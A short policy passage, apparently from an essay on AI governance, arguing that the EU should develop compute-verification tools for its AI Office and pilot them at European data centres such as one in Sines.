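The EU also has a reason to develop this equipment before any agreement exists, because the AI Office needs ways to check developers' claims about computing power. Inspectors in the United States and China would need many of the same tools. European data centres that already run tens of thousands of American chips, such as the one in Sines, would be good places to test them. The Commission could pay for a trial there without asking either superpower to stop anything, though it would need the operators' consent or a new law.
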